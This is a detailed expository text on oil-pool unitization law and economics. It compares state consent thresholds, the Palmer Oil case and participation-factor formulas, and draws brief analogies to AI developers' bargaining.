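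The US government encourages such early agreements on the land it leases to oil companies, which includes much of Wyoming. Congress wrote the policy into federal leasing law in 1930, after competitive drilling at Kettleman Hills in California began to reduce the government's royalties. Once geologists identify a promising formation, the firms holding leases above it form an exploratory unit, usually within six months. They share exploration costs in proportion to their acreage, and a majority can approve the plan.

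If the unit finds oil, the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency in charge, draws a "participating area" around the proven land. Only leases inside it share the revenue, again by acreage. If a unit has four leases of equal size and the first wells prove two of them, each of those two receives half the revenue. If later drilling proves a third, each of the three receives a third, and the fourth gets nothing unless someone finds oil there too. The owner of a promising lease therefore need not worry about sharing revenue with the owners of barren land. A firm that believes the operator is neglecting its lease can drill there itself. If it finds enough oil to produce commercially, it can demand that the lease be added to the participating area and recover a multiple of its drilling costs.

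Firms sign unit agreements partly out of ignorance and partly because of federal leasing rules. Federal law limits how many years a lease can run and how many acres one firm can lease in a state, but it relaxes both limits for land in a unit. In the 1980s, the standard federal lease also required a firm to join a reasonable unit plan within thirty days if the Secretary of the Interior demanded it.

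Older federal fields help separate these inducements from the effect of timing. Firms there could also escape the acreage limit by forming a unit, but they had drilled before they began to negotiate. Their talks dragged on and often collapsed over the same disputes as in Texas and Oklahoma. Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, dates from 1917, but its owners did not unitize it until 1939. Federal law did not encourage units for the first thirteen of those years, which explains some of the delay. Even so, the older fields are the best evidence that timing matters, because they have the same landlord and most of the same rules as the fields that firms unitized early.

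AI developers would be bargaining late in this sense, more like the owners of a half-drilled field than firms about to explore one. Each already has its own chips, data and customers, and knows things about its unreleased models that its rivals can't verify.

### Wyoming, Oklahoma and Texas compared

To measure how much the rules matter, Libecap and Wiggins used regulators' files to calculate the share of each state's oil that came from fieldwide units in each year from 1948 to 1975. Most oil land in Wyoming was federal, so firms there could unitize before drilling. Oklahoma allowed units only on developed land, but its regulator could bind everyone once owners of 63 percent of the acreage agreed. Texas also allowed units only on developed land, and every owner had to consent.

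| Year | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| 1955 | 55% | 25% | 4% |
| 1965 | 70% | 30% | 16% |
| 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

Something other than the rules could have caused these gaps. Disputes about a lease's value fade as its oil runs out, so a state with older fields should have more units. Large fields tend to have more owners, who find it harder to agree. Libecap and Wiggins therefore ran a regression that adjusts for how depleted each state's reserves were and for the average output of its fields. They estimate that in 1975 the federal rules raised Wyoming's share 59 percentage points above what it would have been under the Texas rules, with a standard error of about 4 points. Under average conditions over the whole period, the estimate is 58 points.

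Their estimates for Oklahoma are less steady, at 14 points for 1975 and 37 for average conditions. The 37 looks wrong, because their published coefficients allow an effect of at most about 35 points, and only in a state with no oil left. In the raw data, Oklahoma was never more than 24 points ahead of Texas. The 1975 figure fits the coefficients and is safer to use.

The regression uses 84 yearly figures, but they come from only three places, and the basic rules in each changed little over the period. The estimated effect of the rules therefore includes the effects of any other lasting differences between the states. Wyoming had large leases and a landlord who earned royalties from the whole pool, so the landlord gained nothing when one tenant drained another. Texas had thousands of small producers, and until 1949 its antitrust laws effectively made units illegal. *Land Tenure Patterns and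 Unitization* notes that land ownership also differed between Texas and Oklahoma, and argues that the influence of large and small companies only partly explains why the two states passed such different laws. Owners also influenced the rules, because the small firms that refused to join units lobbied against laws that would have forced them to join.

The comparison also leaves out partial units, which were common in Texas. In 1971 the fifteen largest of them produced 26 percent of the state's oil, and fieldwide units produced another 14 percent. Together they produced 40 percent, compared with 35 percent from fieldwide units in Oklahoma. Texas owners formed many units but often could not get a whole field into one. Of 21 Texas fields that the *Oil and Gas Journal* covered in feature articles between 1950 and 1970, at least 16 had several units. In Oklahoma, 134 of a random sample of 261 fields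 had less than full approval. Under the Texas rule, the owners who had not approved could have kept any of those 134 fields from becoming a single unit.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio (1991), in *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, used bargaining experiments modelled on unit talks to study how information affects the shares people agree on and how it causes talks to fail. In an experiment, the researcher decides what each person knows, so geology and state politics can't confuse the result.

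They drew on earlier experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues, in which two players divided lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a small chance of a cash prize, and one player's prize was larger. Players who knew only their own prize tended to split the tickets evenly. When both knew both prizes, many gave more tickets to the player with the smaller prize, which brought their expected winnings closer together. Equal tickets and equal expected winnings are both plausible ideas of fairness, and two people who start from different ones can easily fail to agree.

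Wiggins and colleagues concluded that imperfect information makes agreement less likely and affects which sharing rules bargainers adopt, and they found this consistent with the problems that Roth's group had identified. An experiment of this kind can support the explanation, but it can't show how many real pools failed for that reason. Oil owners can plausibly divide a unit by acreage, number of wells, past production or the amount of oil in the rock, and each owner can make an honest case for whichever rule gives it the most.

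## Compulsory orders and majority consent

Under a compulsory unitization law, one small firm can no longer block the operation of a pool as a single unit. The owners who want the unit still have to persuade a regulator and most of the other owners, and they still argue over shares.

States moved gradually toward compulsory unitization. *Unitization The Underutilized Tool* (Kramer 2014) begins with California and New Mexico, which passed laws for voluntary units in 1929. In 1940 Louisiana let its regulator order units for secondary recovery (injecting water or gas to push out more oil) and cycling (stripping the valuable liquids from gas and returning the dry gas to the rock). Oklahoma's legislature took up a broader bill in 1941 and passed it in 1945.

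### Petition, hearing and findings

The Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission (IOGCC), an association of oil- and gas-producing states, drafts model laws for its members to copy. According to Rogers's *Significant Cases in Oil and Gas Law* (2011), almost all states have followed its codes in passing unitization laws. A committee that Rogers chaired wrote the 1999 version, which sets out the whole procedure in a few pages.

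Any interested party may petition for a unit, and the state's oil and gas agency may also start the process itself. The petitioner is almost always the company that already operates the wells. Oklahoma Statutes (2014) require the petitioner to map the proposed unit, assert the facts that the agency will have to find, and attach a recommended plan. The petitioner therefore writes the first draft of the unit's terms, including each owner's share of production. The agency then holds a hearing, where engineers and geologists for each side testify.

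Under the model statute, the agency must make findings on need, method and cost before it can order a unit. On need, it must find that running the pool as a unit is necessary to prevent waste, recover more oil or gas, avoid unnecessary wells and protect correlative rights.

A compulsory order requires a finding that the unit is reasonably necessary for some technique that increases total recovery, such as injecting water or gas to keep the pressure up. Older laws accept only certain techniques. Illinois allowed compulsory units only for water floods, and West Virginia's statute covers only secondary recovery of oil. Owners usually turn to those techniques after the natural pressure has run down, so a law limited to them applies when the race to extract the oil is mostly over. The IOGCC wanted to allow for horizontal drilling, so it accepted any cooperative method that brings up more oil.

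The 1999 test requires a finding that the unit's operations will not cost more than the oil is worth. A project can pass this test and still leave the owners worse off. Suppose the owners of an ageing pool expect to recover another $100 million of oil at a cost of $20 million. As a unit, they could flood the rock with water and recover $130 million of oil at a cost of $70 million. The flood passes because $130 million is more than $70 million, but it leaves the owners with $60 million instead of $80 million. Michigan and Colorado avoid this result by comparing the additional cost with the additional oil. The flood fails their test because it adds $50 million in costs but only $30 million of oil.

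An agency that makes all three findings must issue the order, even if it dislikes units or thinks production quotas would be enough.

### What the law means by waste

"Waste" has a wider meaning in oil law than in ordinary speech. IOGCC's *2004 Model Oil and Gas Conservation Act*, a longer code that also covers well spacing and production quotas, defines it to include:

- using up the pool's pressure inefficiently or unnecessarily;
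- storing oil or gas inefficiently;
- placing, drilling or running wells in a way that reduces what the pool can finally yield, drilling unnecessary wells, or losing oil or gas above or below ground;
- producing more than pipelines, storage or reasonable market demand can take;
- any other use or loss that is careless, needless or without valuable result.

Under this definition, both losses in the two-lease example (the oil left in the rock and the surplus wells) are waste, even though no oil is spilled. The wording on market demand is broader still and is the basis for the quotas that critics called price-fixing.

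An owner who drains a neighbour's oil efficiently wastes nothing, so the neighbour's complaint falls under correlative rights. Preventing waste and protecting correlative rights can conflict. For example, the cheapest way to run a pool may be to shut every well on one farm. Under the 2004 act, the regulator's primary duty is to prevent waste, and it must protect correlative rights as far as that duty reasonably allows. The act also relaxes the 1999 statute's requirement that a unit be necessary for both purposes, so that either is now enough.

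### What the order contains

The order must describe the unit's area and planned operations, and specify when they begin and how the unit will end. It must also divide production among the tracts in a "just and reasonable" way, and this division is usually the most disputed term. Owners who have already paid for wells, tanks and pumps get credit for them.

The order also sets how the unit charges its costs and what happens to an owner who doesn't pay. The unit can sell that owner's oil and keep what it is owed. As in forced pooling, the other owners can cover an owner's costs and recover them from its production, here plus a reasonable charge for the service. The owners who pay the costs vote on how to run the unit, in proportion to what they pay. Royalty owners pay no costs, so they have no vote on where the operator drills or how fast it produces. In 2004 IOGCC added a requirement that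 the order name the unit operator and provide a way to remove it.

A unit can cover only one pool or part of one. If the petitioners want to unitize only part, the model statute requires that operating it separately not significantly harm the rest. Oklahoma's section on *Order* (2019) still limits units to land that drilling has shown to be productive. IOGCC's 2004 act includes an optional part that would let states order compulsory units for exploration, before the owners know what their leases are worth.

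### How many owners must approve

The order has no effect until a set percentage of the owners ratify the plan in writing. IOGCC left the percentage blank in 1999, but in 2004 it suggested 60 percent of the owners who pay costs and 60 percent of the royalty owners.

IOGCC surveyed its members' consent thresholds in June 2000. The most common was 75 percent, used by nine states, including Louisiana, Kansas and New Mexico. Oklahoma and Arizona required 63 percent, North Dakota 70, and Colorado, Montana and Wyoming 80. Texas and Maryland had no compulsory unitization law. Oklahoma, Arizona and Colorado still have the same thresholds, but other states may have changed theirs.

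A zero in the survey may not always mean that the regulator's order was enough without ratification. IOGCC recorded that Indiana, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Virginia needed no ratification, but Kramer's 2015 article counts Pennsylvania as a state with no compulsory unitization law. IOGCC also listed Alaska at 0, without the remark it gave the other four, so that entry may only mean that IOGCC had no figure.

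In a hypothetical pool, five operators hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent, and each has votes in proportion to its share.

| Threshold | Smallest group that can approve the plan | Operators who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | The 40 and the 25 (65%) | The 40 |
| 75% | The 40, the 25 and either the 15 or the 12 (80% or 77%) | The 40 |
| 80% | The 40, the 25 and the 15 (exactly 80%) | The 40 and the 25 |
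| 100% | All five | Any of them |

The three largest operators together only just reach 80 percent. If the final formula moved 0.01 percentage points from the 15 percent operator to one of the smaller operators, a fourth operator would have to sign the plan.

Raising the consent threshold mostly gives large owners more power. At 63 percent, an operator needs more than 37 percent of the pool to block a plan alone. At 80 percent it needs more than 20, so the 25 percent operator gains a veto. The 8 percent operator has a veto only if the law requires unanimity, as Texas does. If AI developers voted in proportion to their chips, a developer with 40 percent of the chips could likewise block any plan under a 63 percent rule.

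Oklahoma's regulator has often used its power to force a minority of owners into a unit. In a sample of 261 fields, Libecap and Wiggins found less than full approval in 134. The owners in favour in those fields held between 67 and 99 percent, always more than the required minimum. The law may also have helped secure unanimous approval in the other 127 fields, because a holdout gains little by refusing when the others can go ahead anyway.

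### Counting the royalty owners

Most compulsory unitization laws require a separate vote of royalty owners. The model statute weights their votes by revenue, so landowners who would receive a tenth of the unit's royalties have a tenth of the votes. It excludes overriding royalties, which are shares a company has carved out of its own working interest, for instance to pay a geologist. Otherwise a company could create extra votes by giving pieces of its share to friends.

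Oklahoma's current rule, *Ratification or approval of plan by lessees and owners* in the Oklahoma Statutes, requires approval from companies holding 63 percent of the unit's area and from owners of 63 percent of "the normal one-eighth" royalty. A landowner who bargained for a quarter royalty therefore has the same number of votes as a neighbour who accepted an eighth on a similar tract, whereas under the model statute the landowner would have twice as many.

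Companies that hold leases sometimes own royalties too. Arizona's rule has almost the same wording as Oklahoma's, but it excludes royalties that belong to the lease-holding companies or their subsidiaries. Oklahoma's text, last amended in 2021, has no such exclusion. If the companies own 30 percent of a unit's royalties, they can vote them in Oklahoma, and need only another 33 points from the landowners who hold the other 70 to reach the required 63 percent. If Arizona's rule means 63 percent of the remaining royalties, the companies there would need about 44 points from the same landowners.

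IOGCC's committee found this vote a practical obstacle because royalty owners are numerous and hard to find. A unit that would plainly help them can fail because too few of them return the approval form. Some laws also set a deadline. In Colorado, the order lapses if the owners do not approve it within six months, unless the regulator extends the time for good cause. LaMaster (1986), in *Consent Requirements in Compulsory Fieldwide Unitization*, wrote that the consent rules left several questions likely to cause disputes. He thought only the industry's cooperative habits and the obvious benefits of units had kept them out of court.

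### Changing a unit later

Drilling can show that the pool extends beyond the unit, or that part of the unit has no oil under it. The model statute lets the regulator add land if the owners in the added area approve by the required percentages. Removing land requires the approval of the owners in the original unit. The 2004 act drops that requirement if the regulator finds that the land does not lie over the pool.

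Other amendments go through the same steps as the original order. In Oklahoma, royalty owners don't vote on a change that affects only the companies, according to the section on *Enlargement of area* (2023). In Colorado, though, the regulator cannot change a tract's percentage unless everyone with oil and gas rights in that tract consents. This makes it hard to correct a mistake, since the owners of a tract that received too much have to agree to give some up. A unit lasts until the pool stops producing, unless the regulator dissolves it for good cause.

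### Owners who lose by the order

Owners join a voluntary unit only if they expect to gain, but a compulsory order can bind owners who do not, because all three required findings concern the pool as a whole. Some owners may therefore lose money under an order that meets every requirement.

Suppose the five operators would together make $100 million without a unit and $150 million with one. The 8 percent operator has crowded its wells along its boundary, so it would make $15 million without the unit but only $12 million as its share of the unit's $150 million. If the two largest operators approve the plan and the regulator makes its findings, the small operator ends up $3 million worse off.

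Whether the order has taken its property depends on what it owned. Under the rule of capture, it was entitled to whatever its wells could draw, so it has lost $3 million. Under correlative rights, it was entitled to a fair share of the pool. That share, 8% of the oil, would have been worth $8 million without the unit, so it has gained $4 million and lost only the chance to take its neighbours' oil. IOGCC's 2004 act follows correlative rights, since it measures an owner's share by the recoverable oil under the owner's own land.

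But the operator may have stood to make $15 million because its lease really does hold 15 percent of the oil and the engineers have underestimated its share. In that case the order costs it $3 million that belonged to it under either rule. The operator would make the same complaint in both cases, so the regulator has to decide which case is true, using the kind of evidence that owners cannot agree on when they bargain. The law's defence against the charge of taking property depends on that decision being right.

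### *Palmer Oil v. Phillips*

Opponents of Oklahoma's 1945 Act made these arguments to the Supreme Court of Oklahoma in *Palmer Oil Corp. v. Phillips Petroleum Co.* (1951). The regulator had ordered a unit of about 3,700 acres in Caddo County, over a sandstone that drillers had reached in 1936. The unit included 72 separately owned tracts, about fifty wells and several hundred royalty owners. The Act let companies holding at least half the area petition for a unit. Companies holding 15 percent could cancel the order by written protest within sixty days, without giving a reason, but royalty owners had no vote.

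The court upheld the Act and the order by five votes to four. The objecting lessees argued that the legislature should have allowed a unit only where it would save substantially more oil than the existing conservation laws did. The majority replied that the choice of policy belonged to the legislature. The Act came close to the lessees' test, because it required the regulator to find that the unit would probably recover substantially more oil than the owners would otherwise get.

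Gulf Oil had assigned Palmer Oil the rights to a lease down to 6,000 feet and kept the rights below that depth. The sandstone lay on both sides of the line. During the hearings, Palmer drilled a well to 6,000 feet, struck oil, and claimed all of it under the rule of capture. Palmer also objected to the order because it gave Gulf part of the credit for the oil. The court ruled that the rule of capture gives way once the state undertakes to protect correlative rights. The U.S. Supreme Court had used the same reasoning to uphold Indiana's gas law half a century earlier.

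The majority deferred heavily to the regulator on the facts. The sandstone had faults (breaks in the rock), and the experts disagreed about whether oil could cross them. If it could not, there was more than one pool and the unit was unlawful. The regulator believed the witnesses who said it could, and the court declined to reweigh the testimony because the Act presumed the order valid unless it went against the clear weight of the evidence. Palmer lost for the same reason on the thickness of the sandstone at its well, which Palmer put at 108 feet and the regulator put at 96. An owner who thinks the engineers have undervalued its lease therefore has to win that argument at the hearing.

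The landowners objected that the order overrode their leases, and to a large extent it did. A landowner who had chosen one company to drill now has another, and receives a fixed fraction of the unit's oil instead of a fraction of whatever comes up on the farm. Justice Welch's dissent, which all four opposing justices supported, added smaller losses, such as free gas for the house and limits on how many tanks and pipelines the company could put on the land. Under the current Oklahoma Statutes (2023), work under the unit's plan fulfills every promise in the leases that concerns the pool. Under the model statute, too, a well anywhere in the unit counts as a well on each tract. A lease that would have expired for lack of production stays in force, even if the company never drills on that land.

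The Act also changed some royalties. It guaranteed each landowner one-eighth free of costs and treated anything above that as part of the company's share. A landowner with a three-sixteenths royalty could therefore lose one-sixteenth if the company failed to pay its bills. The majority thought this acceptable because the company still had to pay first, and a landowner who had to pay could claim the money back from it. Welch thought a claim against a company that had already failed to pay was a poor substitute for a royalty free of costs.

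### Public power and private consent

The four dissenters objected most strongly to the role of private companies. Only companies could ask for a unit, a committee of companies ran it, and a minority of companies could cancel it. Justice Davison wrote that the legislature "has created a Frankenstein, under the guise of conservation". The dissenters relied on *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let a majority of coal producers regulate the rest.

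The majority relied instead on *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal tobacco inspections that began only if two-thirds of the growers voted for them. Congress had made the rule and let the growers decide whether it should apply to their market. Oklahoma had long let landowners create irrigation and drainage districts in much the same way. On this reading, the consent rule limits the state's power without giving any of it to the companies, because they can't create a unit without the regulator's findings. In *Carter*, by contrast, no public body had to approve what the majority imposed on the minority. How well this protects the minority depends on the regulator, since the companies draft the plan and the courts defer to the regulator's view of it.

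The 15 percent veto is harder to defend. Under the Act, the regulator "shall vacate" its order if companies holding 15 percent protested, yet the majority wrote that the companies could not undo a unit because that power lay with the regulator. The majority also declined to rule on the veto because nobody had used it. Welch replied that the court could not judge the Act without considering the veto, because the state could override private rights only if a unit was necessary to prevent waste, and a unit could hardly be that necessary if companies holding 15 percent could cancel it for any reason.

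Welch had found a real inconsistency, but fixing it could have left the people he wanted to protect worse off. He conceded that a veto by itself would be a "welcome escape" for owners forced into a unit. In the example with five operators, the 40 and 25 percent operators could have petitioned for a unit under the 1945 Act, but the 15 percent operator could have cancelled it alone, and so could the other two small operators together. Without the veto, the unit would have bound all three. If a unit really is a public necessity, the regulator should, to be consistent, order it without asking the owners, as IOGCC's survey suggests Indiana and Virginia do. Consent rules make more sense as a check on the regulator's judgement, because owners who will pay most of the costs are unlikely to approve a plan that wastes money, whatever the regulator finds.

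The Oklahoma legislature passed a new Act on 26 May 1951, two months after the decision. According to the section on *Legislative finding* (2014), the Act kept the old statement of purpose. It gave royalty owners the vote that the dissenters had said they lacked, and required approval from 63 percent on each side. Kramer reports that the legislature also later repealed the veto. These changes answered the complaint that every royalty owner in a field could object without effect, but not Welch's argument about delegation, because a unit still depended on private owners' consent. The same court upheld the 1945 Act again that October, in *Spiers v. Magnolia Petroleum Co.* (1951), against a landowner who had protested two overlapping units in different layers of rock.

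### Why Texas has no compulsory law

When some Texas owners refuse to sign, the state's oil regulator, the Railroad Commission, commonly approves partial units that leave out their tracts. The usual explanation for Texas's lack of a compulsory unitization law is the political strength of small producers, many of whom were in the position of the 8 percent operator above because of the state's per-well quotas and drilling exceptions. The firms that held out in private talks also lobbied against compulsion, so the states that most need such a law may be the least likely to pass it.

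Subramaniam (2009), in *The Economics of Statewide Compulsory Unitization Statutes*, found strong support for this view in the legislative history of Texas and Oklahoma, where small producers disfavoured unitization. A statistical comparison across states was less conclusive, but suggested that a state was more likely to adopt a compulsory law if its neighbours had one, it already regulated well spacing, and its oil agency was independent.

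MacDonald, in *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation*, thinks Texas also had less need than Oklahoma for a compulsory unitization law. Much of Oklahoma passed into private hands in 160-acre plots during the land runs, when settlers raced to claim farms, while Texas often sold or granted land in far larger blocks. In 1997 the average farm was slightly over 600 acres in Texas and just under 200 in Oklahoma. A field with one operator has little need for unitization, and in MacDonald's random samples of about 300 fields per state, one company operated all the leases in 65 percent of the Texas fields but only 18 percent of the Oklahoma fields.

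Most of those fields are small, however, and the large ones hold much of the oil. Among Texas fields that had produced more than 30 million barrels, only 8 percent were each controlled by a single company, and the average field had 19 operators. About 46 percent of these Texas fields had units, compared with 91 percent of Oklahoma's largest fields, which averaged 37 operators. Ownership records from the late 1990s are also weak evidence of what legislators faced in the 1940s, because companies buy one another's leases as fields age. Divided ownership may well have made Oklahoma more willing to act, but Texas still had many large fields with many operators and no way to compel them to join a unit.

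The Railroad Commission has found other ways to push owners to operate jointly. IOGCC's report mentions the commission's "no-flare" orders, which stopped owners from burning off the gas that comes up with oil. Owners who can't burn the gas must sell it, put it back underground or stop producing, and returning gas to a shared pool works much better as a joint project. *Unitization Formulas Need Scrutiny*, in the Oil & Gas Journal, described orders by the Texas regulator as bringing about "what amounts to unitization". Such orders put pressure on every owner in a field at once, but unlike a compulsory unitization order, they let each owner refuse a unit's terms.

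By the late 1990s some Texas producers wanted a compulsory unitization law. The Permian Basin Petroleum Association, a West Texas trade group, joined other associations in drafting a bill, but no legislator introduced it. Van Taylor, a Republican state senator, later filed the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 177* (2017), whose short title began "Oil and Gas Majority Rights Protection Act". It applied only to secondary recovery and later methods, not to exploration or a field's first years of production, so it would not have limited the early race to extract oil.

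Its terms seem to answer the objections in *Palmer*. The applicant had to offer every owner the same terms and try in good faith to reach a voluntary agreement first. The plan could not reduce anyone's royalty or charge it with costs without a separate paid agreement. A company that refused to sign could offer to sell its interest to the others. If it stayed in and did not pay, the unit could recover at most three times the company's share of the costs. State land was exempt unless the state consented.

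The bill required approval from 70 percent of the working interest and 70 percent of the royalty interest. Royalty owners would receive a ballot by certified mail, with a plain summary of what a vote either way would mean for them, and only returned ballots would count. This would have solved the problem of owners who never answer, but it would have somewhat weakened majority consent. If the owners of half the royalty interest voted, the owners of 35 percent could bind the rest. The bill was still in committee on 11 April 2017, and it died there.

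## Dividing revenue and cost under one operator

Whether the owners sign a unit agreement or a regulator imposes one, the plan must set each tract's share of the oil and the costs. Most units divide the oil itself and let each company sell its own portion, because selling jointly could raise antitrust problems. For the owners, this is nearly equivalent to dividing the revenue, and the examples below treat it that way.

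### Building a participation factor

Engineers usually calculate a tract's participation factor from several measurements. They find the tract's percentage of the pool's total for each measurement, multiply each percentage by its agreed weight, and add up the results.

Four measurements are commonly used to set each tract's share. Acreage is the simplest, and many early units used nothing else, but an acre over thick oil-bearing rock counts the same as an acre at the pool's thin edge. Rock volume corrects for this because engineers multiply the area by the rock's thickness and porosity to find how much space there is for oil. Past output is what the tract's wells produced over a stated period. Remaining reserves are a forecast of what those wells would still produce without a unit.

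Suppose three tracts, North, Middle and South, share a pool, and their owners agree on these weights:

| Measurement | Weight | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acreage | 10% | 400 acres (40%) | 400 acres (40%) | 200 acres (20%) |
| Rock volume (room for oil) | 40% | 10m barrels (20%) | 25m barrels (50%) | 15m barrels (30%) |
| Past output, last six months | 20% | 300,000 barrels (60%) | 100,000 barrels (20%) | 100,000 barrels (20%) |
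| Remaining reserves | 30% | 1m barrels (20%) | 2m barrels (40%) | 2m barrels (40%) |
| Participation factor | | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Middle gets 4 points for acreage (10 percent of 40), 20 for rock volume, 4 for past output and 12 for remaining reserves, for a total of 40 points. If the unit earns $200 million after costs, Middle receives $80 million and the other two receive $60 million each.

North's wells have produced the most, so its owner might propose weights of 10 percent for acreage, 20 for rock volume, 50 for past output and 20 for remaining reserves. North would then get 42 percent, Middle 32 and South 26. North gains $24 million, $16 million of it from Middle and $8 million from South. Each percentage point of weight moved from rock volume to past output gives North another $800,000, because North has 60 percent of the output and only 20 percent of the rock. The owners can disagree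 by this much even if they all accept every measurement in the table, and in real talks they dispute the measurements as well.

State laws require a fair division but mostly leave the weights open. California's statute, which IOGCC reprints, comes closest to giving a method. It starts with what each tract would have earned without a unit and adds a share, based mainly on rock volume, of the extra oil that flooding or injection will bring up. Suppose the three owners could have made $80 million of the $200 million without a unit. If they divide the $80 million by remaining reserves and the other $120 million by rock volume, North gets $40 million, Middle $92 million and South $68 million. Past output counts only as evidence of what the wells can still produce, and North's wells are nearly exhausted.

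### Formulas in use

Real formulas vary widely, even within one state. Rogers's *Fieldwide Unitization* lists the formulas for Alabama's units. Hatter's Pond gives 60 percent of the weight to rock volume and 40 percent to the output of each tract's wells. Fairway uses surface acres alone, Gilbertown uses all the oil each tract had produced up to November 1995, and Central Bluff gives each of its three tracts a third. Rogers says virtually all the formulas use rock volume, but at least eight on the list don't.

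When engineers know more about a pool, its owners can compare more formulas. In the Hartzog Draw field in Wyoming, more than 80 companies spent over three years considering 71 formulas. The most popular one had eleven factors, including peak output, usable wells and two versions of rock volume, but won the support of only 75.89 percent of the working interest. Wyoming normally required 80 percent but let its regulator accept 75 after long good-faith talks. One owner, whose share under the formula was 1.33 percent, sued. In *Gilmore v. Oil & Gas Conservation Commission* (1982), the Wyoming Supreme Court upheld the order, partly because this owner stood to gain 322,000 barrels that nobody would recover without the unit, and partly because no other formula had won as much support.

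Courts seldom overturn a regulator's choice of formula. In Oklahoma, the mineral owner of an undrilled tract objected to a formula that counted current production. An appeals court gave her tract more oil, but in 1996 the state's supreme court restored the regulator's formula, deferring to the regulator on disputed expert evidence, as it had in *Palmer*.

Counting past output also gives owners a reason to produce as much as they can before the unit starts. Many formulas therefore use a period that has already ended. Alabama's Citronelle unit, which dates from 1961, based a third of each tract's share on its output from August 1959 to January 1960. An organisation dividing the fees from a collective licence for AI training data would also have to choose weights and a period, but for works instead of tracts.

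### Credit for wells already drilled

When the unit takes over the owners' equipment, it usually credits them for it in a single settlement. Suppose the equipment on the three tracts is worth $20 million, of which North put in $12 million, Middle $2 million and South $6 million. With participation factors of 30, 40 and 30 percent, their shares of the $20 million are $6 million, $8 million and $6 million. Middle therefore pays North $6 million, and South neither pays nor receives money.

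Colorado, Kansas and South Dakota tell their regulators to leave equipment out when they value a tract, so that the two questions are settled separately. Other units count wells in the formula, and Alabama's Central Fairview unit gives usable wells half of the total weight. If the three owners did the same and North had six of the pool's ten wells, North would receive $60 million for its wells, although its equipment is worth $12 million. Such a weight makes sense only if the number of wells on a tract is a fair guide to the oil beneath it, and owners who drilled along their boundaries have made it a poor guide.

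Owners have to hand over their wells even when that hurts them. In the West Edmond field in Oklahoma, five of the 737 wells drew oil both from the unitized limestone and from a sandstone above it that was outside the unit. The unit planned to take over those wells and plug off the sandstone. Their owners objected that they would lose the sandstone oil unless they drilled new wells. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1951 because the agreement they had signed gave the unit possession of all its wells.

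### Owners who do not pay

A company may fail to pay its share of the costs because it has no money or because it expects the project to lose money. The owners who cover its share recover the money from its oil, plus a charge, as in forced pooling. Without the charge, companies would have little reason to pay up front.

Suppose a company with a tenth of a unit owes $2 million towards a new well, which is equally likely to bring the company $6 million or nothing. If the company pays, it makes $1 million on average. If it refuses, and the others advance the money and can recover only the $2 million, the company keeps $4 million when the well succeeds and loses nothing when it fails, so it makes $2 million on average. If the others can recover twice the unpaid sum, the company makes $1 million on average whether it pays or refuses, so it no longer gains by letting them take the risk.

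Ignoring interest, the multiple that makes an owner indifferent is one divided by the chance of success. A multiple of three therefore suits a well with a one-in-three chance of success. Those odds are plausible for exploration but far too pessimistic for flooding a pool that engineers have studied for years. Voluntary contracts can be much harsher than the "reasonable charge" of the model statute. In Utah, a mineral owner refused to join a unit, and some thirty years later leased her rights to SAM Oil, which joined while the unit was drilling a well near her land. By then the contract set a penalty of 300 percent for owners who had not helped pay for a well. The Utah Supreme Court applied it to SAM Oil in 1991, reasoning that a latecomer would have borne none of the cost if the well had failed.

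### Why cost shares should match revenue shares

Smith and Libecap (1999), in *The Self-Enforcing Provisions of Oil and Gas Unit Operating Agreements*, argue that each company's share of cost must equal its share of revenue, because only then does every company want the plan that makes the pool as a whole worth the most. By their argument, if costs are divided by some other formula once the factors are settled, for instance to win over a reluctant owner, at least some companies will prefer a different plan.

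Suppose a project costs $100 million and adds only $80 million of revenue, and two companies split both 60/40. The larger company would pay $60 million and receive $48 million, a loss of $12 million. The smaller would pay $40 million and receive $32 million, a loss of $8 million. Both would rightly oppose the project, since it loses $20 million overall.

If the smaller company still receives 40 percent of revenue but pays only 20 percent of costs, it would pay $20 million for $32 million of oil. It would gain $12 million, so it would vote for the project. The other company would pay $80 million for $48 million of oil and lose $32 million. Together, the two companies would lose $20 million.

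Unequal shares can also block good projects. If the same $100 million brought in $130 million, the larger company would pay $80 million, receive $78 million and vote no. A company gains from a project only if each dollar spent brings in more than the company's cost share divided by its revenue share. That figure is 50 cents for the smaller company and $1.33 for the larger one. If each company's cost share equaled its revenue share, the figure would be one dollar for both.

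The larger company could pay the smaller one to drop the wasteful project. Smith and Libecap think such payments settle only one dispute at a time, since a change in oil prices or technology will soon produce another. Equal shares keep working when conditions change, so the contract can be short and doesn't need to specify in advance when to drill or how much to inject. When the unit takes in new land, the existing owners' shares shrink in proportion, and nobody has to renegotiate the formula.

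The rule leaves out royalties. A company that owes a one-eighth royalty pays the whole cost of its share but keeps seven-eighths of the revenue, so it needs about $1.14 of oil to break even on each dollar it spends. With a one-quarter royalty, it needs $1.33. Two companies whose unit shares match perfectly can therefore disagree about a project that yields $1.20 of oil for each dollar spent. The remaining gap is narrower than the one in the example.

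The Arkansas Supreme Court reached a similar rule on grounds of fairness in *Williams v. Arkansas Oil and Gas Commission* (1991). A compulsory order used one formula for the natural flow of oil and another for the later injection stage, and its loose wording might have let the operator charge some companies for early spending at their higher, later percentages. The court held that it would be illegal to charge companies a larger percentage of the expenses than they received of the production. According to Rogers, the court overruled the decision in 2006, but on the separate issue of what new evidence judges may hear when they review such orders.

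### Sixty contracts

Smith and Libecap checked their rule against 60 unit contracts from seven US states and Alberta, Canada. The contracts dated from 1934 to 1992, and each had two to 113 companies as parties.

| Type of unit | Contracts | Equal cost and revenue shares |
|---|---|---|
| One set of shares for the whole pool and its whole life | 27 | 27 |
| Different shares in different production phases | 19 | 19, within each phase |
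| Separate shares for the oil zone and the gas zone | 11 | 1 |
| Both phases and zones | 3 | 0 |

In all, 47 of the 60 contracts met the rule. They came from regulators' and companies' files and were not a random sample, so the total is weak evidence of how common equal shares are in the industry. The pattern across the rows is much harder to attribute to chance. Companies used equal shares wherever they could agree on a single formula, and almost never where they had divided the pool into an oil zone and a gas zone.

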